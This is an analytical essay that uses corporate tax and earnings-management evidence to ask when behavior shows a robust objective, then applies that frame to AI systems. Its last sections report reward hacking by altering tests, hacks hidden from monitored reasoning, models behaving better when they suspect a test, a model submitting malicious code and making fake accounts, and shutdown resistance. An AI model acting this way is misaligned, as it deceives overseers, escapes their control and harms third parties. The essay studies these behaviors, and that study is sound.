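The argument from cost works better for all-or-nothing choices, where, as Kopczuk points out, the equal-cost reasoning fails. Suppose one owner spends $2,000 on legal fees to save $12,000 in tax, which shows only that the owner values a dollar of tax savings at 17 cents or more. Another owner spends $10,000 on running a branch in a low-tax town and also saves $12,000, which shows a value of at least 83 cents. The second choice rules out more weak objectives than the first, as long as the branch brings in no customers and the owner didn't misjudge the cost. Spending $10,000 on legal fees for a new company structure would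 show the same thing, because the evidence comes from the cost relative to the saving, not from the change in the firm's operations.

### Can one response be enough?

The definitions support a third position, that no single response can establish a robust objective. Plasticity requires at least two routes to the same outcome, and Kenton and colleagues' test compares a system's behavior in at least two sets of circumstances.

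This is too strict if taken literally, because evidence for an objective comes in degrees, and one elaborate response can be convincing. If a firm sets up three companies in two countries so that a single royalty goes untaxed, habit is a poor explanation, because few routines would produce that arrangement by accident. But many responses may add little if they are all alike. A bookkeeper who copies last year's return and one who is trying to save tax will both put the engineer under "research" ten years in a row.

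The strength of a response as evidence of a robust objective depends on how much more likely the response is if the firm has such an objective than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these comparisons. The probabilities in this example are illustrative and do not come from data.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the furniture maker has a robust objective of lowering its tax or is just following a fixed routine. The firm relabels the engineer's salary. The observer thinks there was a probability of 0.8 that it would do so if it had the objective, and 0.6 if it was following a routine, since many routines produce favorable labels. The tax agency then closes that route, and the firm switches to a new one. The probability of a switch is 0.7 with the objective, because the firm might find every alternative too expensive, and only 0.1 with the routine. The observer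 multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each observation:

1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) × (0.7 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 9.3

| What the observer knows | Probability of a robust objective |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The firm relabeled the salary | 57% |
| It then switched to a new route when the agency closed the first | 90% |
| It instead paid the extra tax when the agency closed the first | 31% |

The relabeling barely changes the odds, while the switch multiplies them by seven. The result would be the same if the first response had been an early invoice or an abandoned saw with the same two probabilities.

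The 90 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that a routine rarely leads to a switch. If the firm's tax adviser sends every client a replacement scheme as soon as the agency closes an old one, a firm without any objective might switch with probability 0.4, and the figure falls to 70 percent. Even with the original probabilities, an observer who initially thinks that only one such firm in ten has a robust objective ends at 51 percent.

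Paying the extra tax is also ambiguous. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an AI system that consistently fails to reach an outcome may lack the ability rather than the goal. Similarly, a small workshop without an accountant may want a lower tax bill as much as a large firm does. The probability that such a workshop pays despite having the objective should therefore be higher than 0.3, which would raise the 31 percent.

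The example also allows only two explanations. A bookkeeper who works through a list of ten tax schemes, moving to the next whenever the agency bans one, is following a fixed routine but will look flexible until the list runs out. More fundamentally, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. These doubts may matter little to a tax agency deciding whether to close one more loophole. The agency needs to know whether the firm will find another route, and for the next few years the list and a genuine objective lead to the same forecast.

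### Indifference to the purpose of a rule

Relabeling is better evidence that the firm places little value on what the rule was supposed to achieve than that the firm has a robust objective. This is also an inference, and it requires only simple arithmetic.

Suppose the furniture maker can get a tax cut by reporting $50,000 of research. It could test new joints, which would cost $20,000 after taxes and after counting the profit from better tables. Or it could rename the engineer's salary, which would cost $1,000 in paperwork and expected penalties. Let G be the value of the tax cut to the owner, and a the amount the owner would pay to bring about the extra research for its own sake. The two options are worth

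relabeling: G − 1,000

real research: G − 20,000 + a

If the owner knows about both options and chooses to relabel, a must be less than $19,000. G appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. The owner would make the same choice whether they wanted the tax cut to buy a boat, pay the carpenters more or impress the bank. The choice therefore gives an upper bound on how much the owner cares about research, but no information about why the owner wants the tax cut.

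"Indifference" is a slight exaggeration, because an owner who would have paid $10,000 for the sake of research would also have relabeled. The inference fails if the owner honestly believed that the engineer was doing research, because the owner may have thought the rule's purpose was already met. It also fails for a hospital that starts to record complications its patients really have.

A real response in the direction the government wanted doesn't prove that a firm cares about the purpose of the rule. The Chinese manufacturers that joined the InnoCom program did somewhat more research, but the program paid them to do so. To show that it cares, a firm would have to choose real research when it knew that a false label would cost less.

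If a tax exists only to raise revenue, relabeling is no better evidence of a firm's objectives than a real response. The government gets less money whether the furniture maker renames a salary or gives up a saw, and neither choice suggests that the owner cares about public revenue.

A firm can also be indifferent to a rule's purpose without having any objective. The clerk who copies an old job title may never have thought about overtime law. A false label may therefore show that a firm disregards a rule, but that isn't enough to conclude that the firm is determined to defeat it.

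### Which outcome the firm is pursuing

The furniture maker could be pursuing a lower tax bill, a higher after-tax profit or more money for the owner's retirement, even if it switches routes every time the tax agency closes one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a mouse to illustrate this problem. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each goal would lead it down the same path. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, and that a score for it only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

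A means to a goal can also look like the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its behavior must look at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. So if the engineer's heading affects the owner's wealth only through the firm's taxable income, the firm will seem to pursue low taxable income at least as strongly as wealth. Observing the same behavior for more years would not show which of the two the firm is pursuing.

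To tell whether a system pursues something for its own sake or only as a means to a goal, researchers have to break the link between the two. Arghal and colleagues did this with an AI system that had to cross a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the system fetched the key in every trial. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The system still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. It ignored the key in most trials, which suggests that it had been fetching it mainly to reach the goal. But it also had some tendency to pursue the key itself, which a study that kept the door in place would have missed.

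A firm usually lowers its tax by reporting less income, but tax rules occasionally break that link. Iranian companies could lower their tax by reporting faster growth, and some of them apparently reported income they hadn't earned. Those companies were not pursuing low taxable income for its own sake. The American firms that paid millions of dollars in tax on profits they had allegedly invented cannot have put a low tax bill above everything else.

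Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that an observer could, in principle, identify a system's goal if the observer could place the system in any environment. The proof assumes that the system always chooses the best action for its goal and keeps exactly the same goal in new environments. A tax agency cannot redesign the law just to learn what a furniture maker wants. A furniture maker who overlooks a deduction also violates the first assumption.

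## Do firms behave as if they had a robust objective?

When a government blocks a common way of lowering taxes or raising reported profits, or makes it riskier, researchers can check whether firms reach the same outcome another way. The best-known American example involves companies trying to raise their reported profits rather than lower their taxes.

### Reaching an earnings target another way

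Investors check whether a listed company made a profit, whether it earned more than last year, and whether it matched analysts' forecasts. A company that is about to fall just short can adjust its accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs in a different period from the cash. For instance, the furniture maker could assume that fewer customers will fail to pay, which would raise its reported profit without changing how the workshop operates.

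It could also change what the workshop does. Suppose its rent and other fixed production costs are $100,000 a year, and it makes and sells 1,000 tables. Accountants spread these costs over the tables produced, so each table is assigned $100. If the workshop makes 1,250 tables and still sells 1,000, each table is assigned only $80. The firm then subtracts $80,000 of fixed costs from its sales instead of $100,000, and reports $20,000 more profit. The other $20,000 stays in the accounts as part of the value of the 250 unsold tables. The firm has less cash than if it had made only 1,000 tables, because it has also paid for the wood and labor in the extra 250. Accountants call this real earnings management. Cutting research or advertising to reach a target is another form.

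In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act required executives to certify their company's accounts, and they could have to return bonuses if the accounts broke the rules. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for a switch from accounting manipulation to real manipulation. Their 2007 revision covers 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated the accruals that a company's sales growth and equipment would normally produce, and treated the rest as a sign of accounting manipulation. They treated unusual levels of production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending, such as research and advertising, as signs of real manipulation.

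Accrual manipulation grew until the Act and then fell. Real manipulation had been declining, but it was higher after the Act. The table covers companies that only just reached a target. Their profit, or the increase in it, was less than 0.5 percent of assets, or they matched the forecast or beat it by at most a cent per share.

| Target just reached | Unusual accruals before the Act | Unusual accruals after | Real manipulation index before | Real manipulation index after |
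|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss | 7.3% of assets | 5.2% | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Last year's profit | 4.8% | 2.9% | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecast | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.087 | −0.034 |

After the Act, companies that landed just above a target relied less on accruals and apparently more on changes to their operations. A robust objective of meeting targets would produce this pattern.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The table compares groups of companies, and those that barely avoided a loss in 2004 may not be the ones that did so in 1995. The second weakness is more serious. Cohen, Dey and Lys report that companies just above a target showed less real manipulation than other companies, both before and after the Act. These companies should have shown more if they had reached the target by overproducing and cutting research.

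The index may be part of the problem. A company that cuts research to raise its profit lowers its discretionary spending, so an index of manipulation should subtract this spending. Cohen, Dey and Lys instead describe adding it to the other two measures. The separate measures for all companies are easier to interpret. After the Act, production costs were unusually high and discretionary spending was unusually low, as we would expect if companies had switched to real manipulation.

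Cohen, Dey and Lys do not credit the law alone, because the scandals had also made auditors and investors more vigilant. The cause matters more for judging the Act than for judging how companies responded, since accounting manipulation had become riskier either way.

Later studies disagree about that. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, replicated many of the original results, but found that the trends depend on some choices of research design and that the substitution between the two methods was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that real manipulation fell after the reforms, and that accrual manipulation later returned to its old level. If those results are right, companies held back on accrual manipulation until it felt safe again,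 rather than replacing it with real manipulation.

A narrower test uses regulatory comment letters instead of comparing whole eras. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, must review each company's filings at least once every three years, and it sends a comment letter if it has questions. The reviewers focus on accounting and disclosure, and do not judge whether a transaction was a good idea. A letter therefore makes accounting manipulation riskier for one company at a known date, but does little to discourage overproduction.

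Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Switch Up*, studied letters in filings from 2004 to 2013. They reversed the signs of cash flow and discretionary spending so that a higher index always meant more manipulation. In the two years after a letter, accrual manipulation fell and real manipulation rose. When they matched each company with one of similar size that had received no letter, the differences were in the same direction but less certain. If letters had no effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 8 or 9 percent of the time.

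Managers' own accounts also support the idea of a switch. Cohen, Dey and Lys quote a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, in which 80 percent of participants said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if it meant a small loss in value. How many companies actually switched to such cuts and delays after 2002 is still in dispute.

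### Factories and patents that support a label

An unsold table is a real product, but the firm made it to change a number in its accounts. American companies' plants in Puerto Rico served a similar purpose, because a company could report mainland profits on the island only if it had operations there. Grubert and Slemrod point out in *The Effect of Taxes on Investment and Income Shifting to Puerto Rico* that the true tax rate on a new plant therefore depended on how much other income the plant would help the company shift. Suárez Serrato (2020) reports in *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* that by 1995 the tax credits were worth $5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the companies' affiliates paid in wages on the island.

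In 1996 Congress repealed the credit and phased it out over ten years. Companies determined to keep their taxes low could have turned to another tax haven. In *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019) identified 682 companies that had an establishment in Puerto Rico in 1995, and searched the annual filings of those they could match for mentions of operations in places such as Ireland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands. After the repeal, these companies were only 2.8 percent more likely than similar ones to mention a new haven, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They were more likely to mention Ireland and less likely to mention Singapore.

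Investors did not expect an easy switch either. After two announcements that the government meant to end the credit, the exposed companies' share prices fell by an average of 1.4 percent relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. Companies that already had affiliates in other havens did no better than the rest.

The filings do not show how much profit a company reported in each place, so a company that already had an Irish subsidiary could have shifted more profit there without mentioning a new country. But any such shifting fell well short of replacing the lost credit. Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, estimates that the exposed companies' effective tax rates rose by 4.65 to 6 percentage points relative to other companies'.

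They also cut their worldwide investment by 10 percent and their employment in the mainland United States by 6.7 percent relative to similar companies, and the foreign share of their investment rose by 12 percent. Garrett and Suárez Serrato note that only 344 companies claimed the credit in 1995, so about half of the 682 probably had no credit to lose. The effect on the companies that had used it may therefore have been larger than these averages.

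A tax break in Puerto Rico supported jobs in Ohio by lowering the return that mainland investments had to earn. Suppose a company earns another $100 on the mainland and can report $40 of it, untaxed, on the island. At a 35 percent tax rate, it pays $21 instead of $35. If money costs the company 10 percent a year, and ignoring deductions for equipment, a mainland investment has to earn 12.7 percent before tax if the company can report income this way and 15.4 percent if it can't. A project that would earn 14 percent is therefore worth doing only with the tax break.

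Suárez Serrato interprets these results through Slemrod's hierarchy, in which a company adjusts its real operations once it has run out of ways to move profits on paper. This differs from the switch after Sarbanes-Oxley, because a company that overproduces can still reach its earnings target, while one that cancels a project in Ohio doesn't get its old tax rate back. It has accepted the higher rate and stopped making investments that are no longer profitable. A company that pursues after-tax profit would do the same, and this is evidence against the idea that these companies would secure a low tax rate by whatever route remained.

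The companies may have failed to switch to other havens more because of what those havens offered than because of their own aims. Puerto Rico let companies bring profits home at once without paying American tax, while other havens only let them postpone the tax. Companies also had patents, staff and factories on the island, which are harder to move than bank deposits. Garrett and Suárez Serrato cite a 2014 study by Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, which found that after many havens signed agreements to share information in 2009, deposits did move to havens that had not signed.

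The state add-back rules mentioned earlier are another case. Suppose a company in a state with an 8 percent income tax deducts a $400,000 royalty that it pays each year to its own subsidiary in a state that doesn't tax such income. The royalty saves it $32,000 a year. An add-back rule removes that saving, so a patent that could have justified the royalty is worth less to the company.

Li, Ma and Shevlin (2021), in *The Effect of Tax Avoidance Crackdown on Corporate Innovation*, studied how these rules affected innovation at American listed companies. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, they used data from 1997 to 2005 and measured innovation by the number of patents for inventions. They estimated that innovation fell by 4.77 percentage points as a result of the rules.

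Part of the fall in patents could be a change in legal form rather than a fall in invention. A patent gives a company a basis for charging its subsidiary a royalty. If that advantage ends, the company may make the same discovery and keep it secret. Figures on research staff would help separate the two explanations, as they would for the American companies that reported less research in 2022.

In each of these cases, a company did something real partly because of what it could then report. The size of the plant or the research budget shows how much the company would spend to make that report, but it is poor evidence that the company valued the plant or the research for its own sake.

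### Savings that firms leave unclaimed

A company with a robust objective of lowering its tax bill should at least collect money the government already owes it. For many years, an American company could carry a loss back for a refund of past taxes or forward to reduce future ones. The refund was usually the better choice, because it came sooner and did not depend on future profits.

Eric Zwick examined this choice in a 2021 article, using about 1.2 million observations from corporate tax returns. Only 37 percent of eligible companies claimed the refund, and a simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain why the others didn't. Many may have recovered at least part of the money by using the loss later, but they gave up an earlier and safer payment.

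Managers can also misjudge the tax on a decision they do consider. John Graham and three co-authors surveyed companies and reported in 2017 that many used an average tax rate to evaluate projects, when they should have used the marginal rate. Suppose the furniture maker earns $200,000 and pays 20 percent on the first $100,000 and 30 percent on the rest. Its tax is $50,000, an average of 25 percent, but it pays 30 percent on anything more it earns. If money costs the firm 10 percent a year and it gets no deduction for a new saw, the saw has to earn 14.3 percent before tax to break even. A manager who uses the average rate will think 13.3 percent is enough, and may buy a saw that earns 14 percent and loses money after tax.

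The manager in this example takes tax into account, but would respond to changes in the average rate instead of the upper rate. If the government raised the upper rate from 30 to 40 percent, the average rate would rise only from 25 to 30 percent, so the manager would treat a ten-point increase as a five-point one. An outside observer might conclude that the firm cared little about tax, when its manager had actually miscalculated.

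It is clearer who makes the decisions in small companies run by their owners. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Tax Responsiveness* (Massenz, 2024) linked ten years of Dutch company tax returns to the personal returns of the companies' owner-managers. The marginal corporate tax rate was five percentage points higher above €200,000 of taxable income. On average, companies lowered their taxable income by about 0.5 percent, or €1,000, in response, which implies an elasticity of only 0.08.

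The elasticity varied widely around that average. It was more than three times as high among companies that used special deductions for investments in energy saving and the environment, and about 0.4 in farming, forestry and fishing. Some companies reported incomes near the threshold again and again. They tended to be large and to use these deductions repeatedly, and many of their owners also kept their own incomes close to personal income tax thresholds.

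Massenz found good evidence that tax was the reason. Unincorporated businesses fall under the personal income tax, whose rate does not change at €200,000. Their owners showed no unusual use of the deductions at that income, but did near the point where the top personal rate began. In years when the corporate tax rate was the same above and below €200,000, corporations showed no unusual use there either. Both groups showed unusual use only where the deductions saved more tax, so a liking for round numbers is a poor explanation.

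Companies at the threshold responded mainly by changing the timing of their investments. They claimed the deductions in consecutive years, apparently by splitting investments between those years, but grew no faster than similar investing companies just above or below the threshold. An owner who manages both a company's income and a personal income around their separate thresholds, year after year, comes closer to having a robust objective than the average Dutch company does. However, an accountant who applies the same routine to both tax returns could produce much the same record.

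### Whose objective is it?

If the owner's behavior is similar on two kinds of tax return, the objective may belong to the owner and not to the company. Large companies have many owners, and executives make the decisions. In a 2010 article, Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew followed 908 executives as they moved between companies. Some executives were associated with low effective tax rates at one company after another, even after accounting for differences between the companies. A company's effective tax rate differed by about 11 percent between the quarter of executives who avoided the most tax and the quarter who avoided the least.

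The study suggests that a company's apparent objective may change when its chief executive does. But a board that already wants to pay less tax may look for an executive known for doing so. In that case, the objective would come from the board, and the executive would supply the skill to achieve it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study cases where executives left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as illness.

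Pay can also give executives a different objective from the shareholders'. By 2001 options made up as much as 45 percent of top executives' pay. Cohen, Dey and Lys found that accrual manipulation was more common in companies whose top executives held more shares and more options that they could not yet exercise. These executives gain if the share price is high when they sell, but a shareholder who plans to keep the shares for 20 years has little to gain from a research cut that lifts this year's profit.

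When a company keeps finding new ways to lower its taxes, outside advisers may be supplying both the methods and the persistence. Zwick compared companies before and after they changed tax preparers, including cases where a preparer had died or moved away. More sophisticated preparers made small companies more likely to claim their refunds, though the owners presumably wanted the money just as much before the change. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes with a series of shelters that had produced at least $11 billion in false losses. KPMG had developed one of these shelters, BLIPS, to replace an earlier one, OPIS. A client who moved from OPIS to BLIPS would have appeared to be searching for new ways to lower their taxes, although KPMG had done the searching. These clients were individuals, but a company that buys a standard scheme is in the same position.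 Predicting a company's next move may therefore require knowing who advises it.

Managers may also put reported profit ahead of tax savings, as did those at the companies mentioned earlier that paid tax on invented earnings. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Maydew studied 27 of these companies, which the SEC had accused of accounting fraud between 1996 and 2002. The companies had together overstated their earnings by about $3.36 billion and paid about $320 million in tax on the overstatement, nearly ten cents per invented dollar. They could have left the false profits off their tax returns, but a large gap between reported and taxable profits might have aroused suspicion.

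These companies were an extreme group, because the SEC had already singled them out. Still, their behavior fits the evidence on earnings targets better than any account in which companies put tax savings first. In both cases managers gave up cash. In one they paid tax on profits that did not exist, and in the other they paid workers to make tables that nobody had ordered.

### When inattention explains too much

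An economist who believes that firms pursue after-tax profit has a ready answer to the unclaimed refunds. Learning the rules takes time, and managers have other things to do. A firm will act on a tax saving only if

tax saving > ordinary cost + attention cost

The Dutch companies fit this easily. A company that is €1,000 over the threshold saves only €50 by moving below it, less than an hour of an accountant's time costs. Its failure to respond is almost no evidence that it doesn't aim to lower its tax.

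The same answer can explain any failure to act. Suppose the furniture maker would gain $4,000, before paperwork costs of $1,000, by claiming a refund now instead of saving its loss for later. If the firm doesn't claim, the economist can say that its attention cost must be above $3,000. If the gain were $40,000 and the firm still didn't claim, the economist could say that the attention cost must be above $39,000. No failure to act can count against the objective as long as the economist calculates the attention cost from that failure.

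To make the claim testable, the economist has to measure separately how much attention a choice requires, or predict how the need for attention will affect other choices. For example, more firms should claim refunds when the refunds are larger or when a better-informed preparer takes over the paperwork. Zwick's result for small companies supports the second prediction. If the furniture maker will spend an evening redating an invoice to save $500 but ignores a refund worth $3,000 after costs, the economist also has to explain why the refund takes at least six times as much attention. An unfamiliar form might be a good reason, if the economist would also have expected it to deter other firms.

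Competing aims raise the same difficulty. A company may want after-tax profit, a high share price, a good reputation and a quiet life for its managers. An observer can then attribute tax avoidance to the desire for profit, paying tax on invented earnings to concern for the share price, and ignoring a refund to the managers' wish for a quiet life. Such a list of aims may well be true of most companies, but it rules out no behavior unless the observer says beforehand which aim will prevail and how much of the others the company will give up for it.

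The objective of meeting earnings targets passes this test better than most because it implies that companies will turn to real manipulation, such as overproduction and research cuts, when accounting manipulation becomes riskier. Cunningham and colleagues found such a switch after SEC comment letters. But *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that real manipulation fell after the reforms. This counts against the objective unless its defenders can explain why companies did not switch, without inventing a new aim to fit the result.

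## What does the distinction imply for reading evasive behavior in AI systems?

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which the workers and the tax authority were both programs that learned by trial and error. The workers gathered materials and built houses for money, and the tax authority set new income tax rates for each simulated year. Every worker learned whatever behavior brought it the most money for the least effort. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax.

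Alternating between years of low and high income saves tax only if the marginal rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on a worker's first 100 coins in a year and 20 percent on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, the steady worker would pay 40 and the alternating one 60.

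An economist would call this a timing response. Nobody had programmed it, but Zheng and colleagues had written the workers' objective, so they knew that it covered money and effort and contained nothing about tax. With today's language models, developers choose which outputs to reward in training, but they have to infer from a model's behavior what aims, if any, the training produced.

*The AI Economist* (2021), a later version, compares the planner's taxes with rates from a formula by Emmanuel Saez, which takes an elasticity as an input. In one economy with four workers, the product of equality and productivity was more than 12 percent higher under the planner's taxes than under the formula's. This is likely because the planner learned its rates while the workers were adapting to them, whereas the formula represents their response with a fixed number.

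### The terms in an AI setting

Developers now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks by editing files, running programs and visiting websites. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program and forbids it to change the tests that check the repair. The agent changes a test anyway, and the program passes with the fault still in it. This is reward hacking, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The company then trains the agent with a penalty for changing tests, and reports of changed tests fall almost to zero.

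If the agent now repairs the program, it has changed its conduct, which is a real response. If it repairs the program only when something about the task suggests that it is being evaluated, and cheats the rest of the time, that corresponds to a timing response. If it cheats as often as before but describes the changed test as routine maintenance, it has relabeled its conduct. The company's reports could look the same in all three cases.

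The analogy between taxpayers and AI systems is weakest for timing. When high-earning Danes moved pay out of December, the extra pay in January almost exactly matched what was missing. A model that behaves well in 100 tests does not have to commit 100 violations afterwards to make up for it. Researchers also can't look for violations postponed until after testing unless someone monitors the model in real use.

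A model can also "respond" in two different ways. It may react to a new instruction much as a firm reacts to a new tax rule, with its internal settings unchanged, whereas a penalty in training changes the settings themselves. If a tax agency closed every workshop that recorded its work as "maintenance" and left open those that recorded it as "research", maintenance entries would disappear even though no bookkeeper had changed a heading or thought about the agency. Training can likewise favor misleading accounts without the model ever weighing the penalty against the benefit.

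### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

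These percentages measure different things, so the table puts them on one scale. It starts from 100 hacks and assumes that hacking grew by 26 percent, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the reasoning leaves out | 11 | 46 |

Hacking rose by about a quarter, and hacks not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. Someone who only searched the reasoning for telltale words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Hacks that were mentioned fell by only about 10 percent, so the model apparently also wrote less about each of them.

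In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in talk. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was also small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

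Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and others that had found the same pattern with a deliberate penalty. The researchers rewarded agents in training for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept hacking and wrote reasoning that hid the intent.

A false account can also appear when nobody penalizes an honest one. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs with openly available models and a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original models had written about genuine attempts, and the penalty favored similar text. If so, the false reasoning was not chosen to mislead anyone, much like an outdated heading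 that a bookkeeper copies from last year's tax return.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that it deliberately weakens. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the fall may be a timing response.

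Anthropic has also looked for such suspicion inside the model. In its behavioral audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored six or more out of ten in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

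Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole fall in violations, from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92 percent of the scenarios. This rough calculation assumes that Mythos 5.2 breaks no limits when it suspects a test and otherwise breaks them as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspected a test in only 43 percent of the scenarios, and still broke no limits in those, its violation rate in the other 57 percent would be 5.4 percent, and most of the fall would be real.

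The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Even at this rate, suspicion is unlikely to account for the whole fall, because a passing thought about a test often changes nothing, and the figures come from different tests. To find out how much it explains, researchers need the rate of violations when the model doesn't suspect a test. In the same post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of testing has on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

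The direction is uncertain because a model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is artificial. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model could reach the real internet, and AISI ran it without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

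Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Taken at face value, this means the model broke limits when it believed that nobody real would suffer, which is the opposite of behaving well when it suspects a test. Tests would then overstate how often it breaks limits in real use.

There is reason to doubt that the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies of the original environment. The model again frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from several developers.

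Anthropic tried removing the model's stated reason when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving Mythos 5. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. If the belief that the targets were simulated had guided the model's conduct, weakening that belief should have made more difference. The stated belief may therefore have been closer to a label, like "manager" in a carpet cleaner's job title, than to the reason for the attack.

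But a direct question can also prompt the model to make a judgment it never made during the task. A bookkeeper who gives an auditor the right heading for an expense may still have entered the wrong one earlier, in a hurry. In guidance on judging such transcripts, Anthropic points out that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and acts anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence in either case, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

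Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or greater awareness of testing, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More realistic tests would help separate these explanations. AISI has built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. An unannounced tax change works similarly, because firms can't retime income around a date they don't know.

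### Goals, unclear instructions, habits and imitation

Even a model that breaks a rule in a perfectly realistic setting may not have a robust objective. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, studied videotapes and concluded in 1979 that Nim was often copying signs the teachers had just made.

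Unclear instructions can produce behavior that looks like a will to survive. The research organization Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied this setting in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers told it that complying with the shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting.

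That result covers one model, but *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete their task, and the rate depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow it was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. A drive to survive doesn't easily explain this difference, because a system with that drive would gain as much from resisting in either case.

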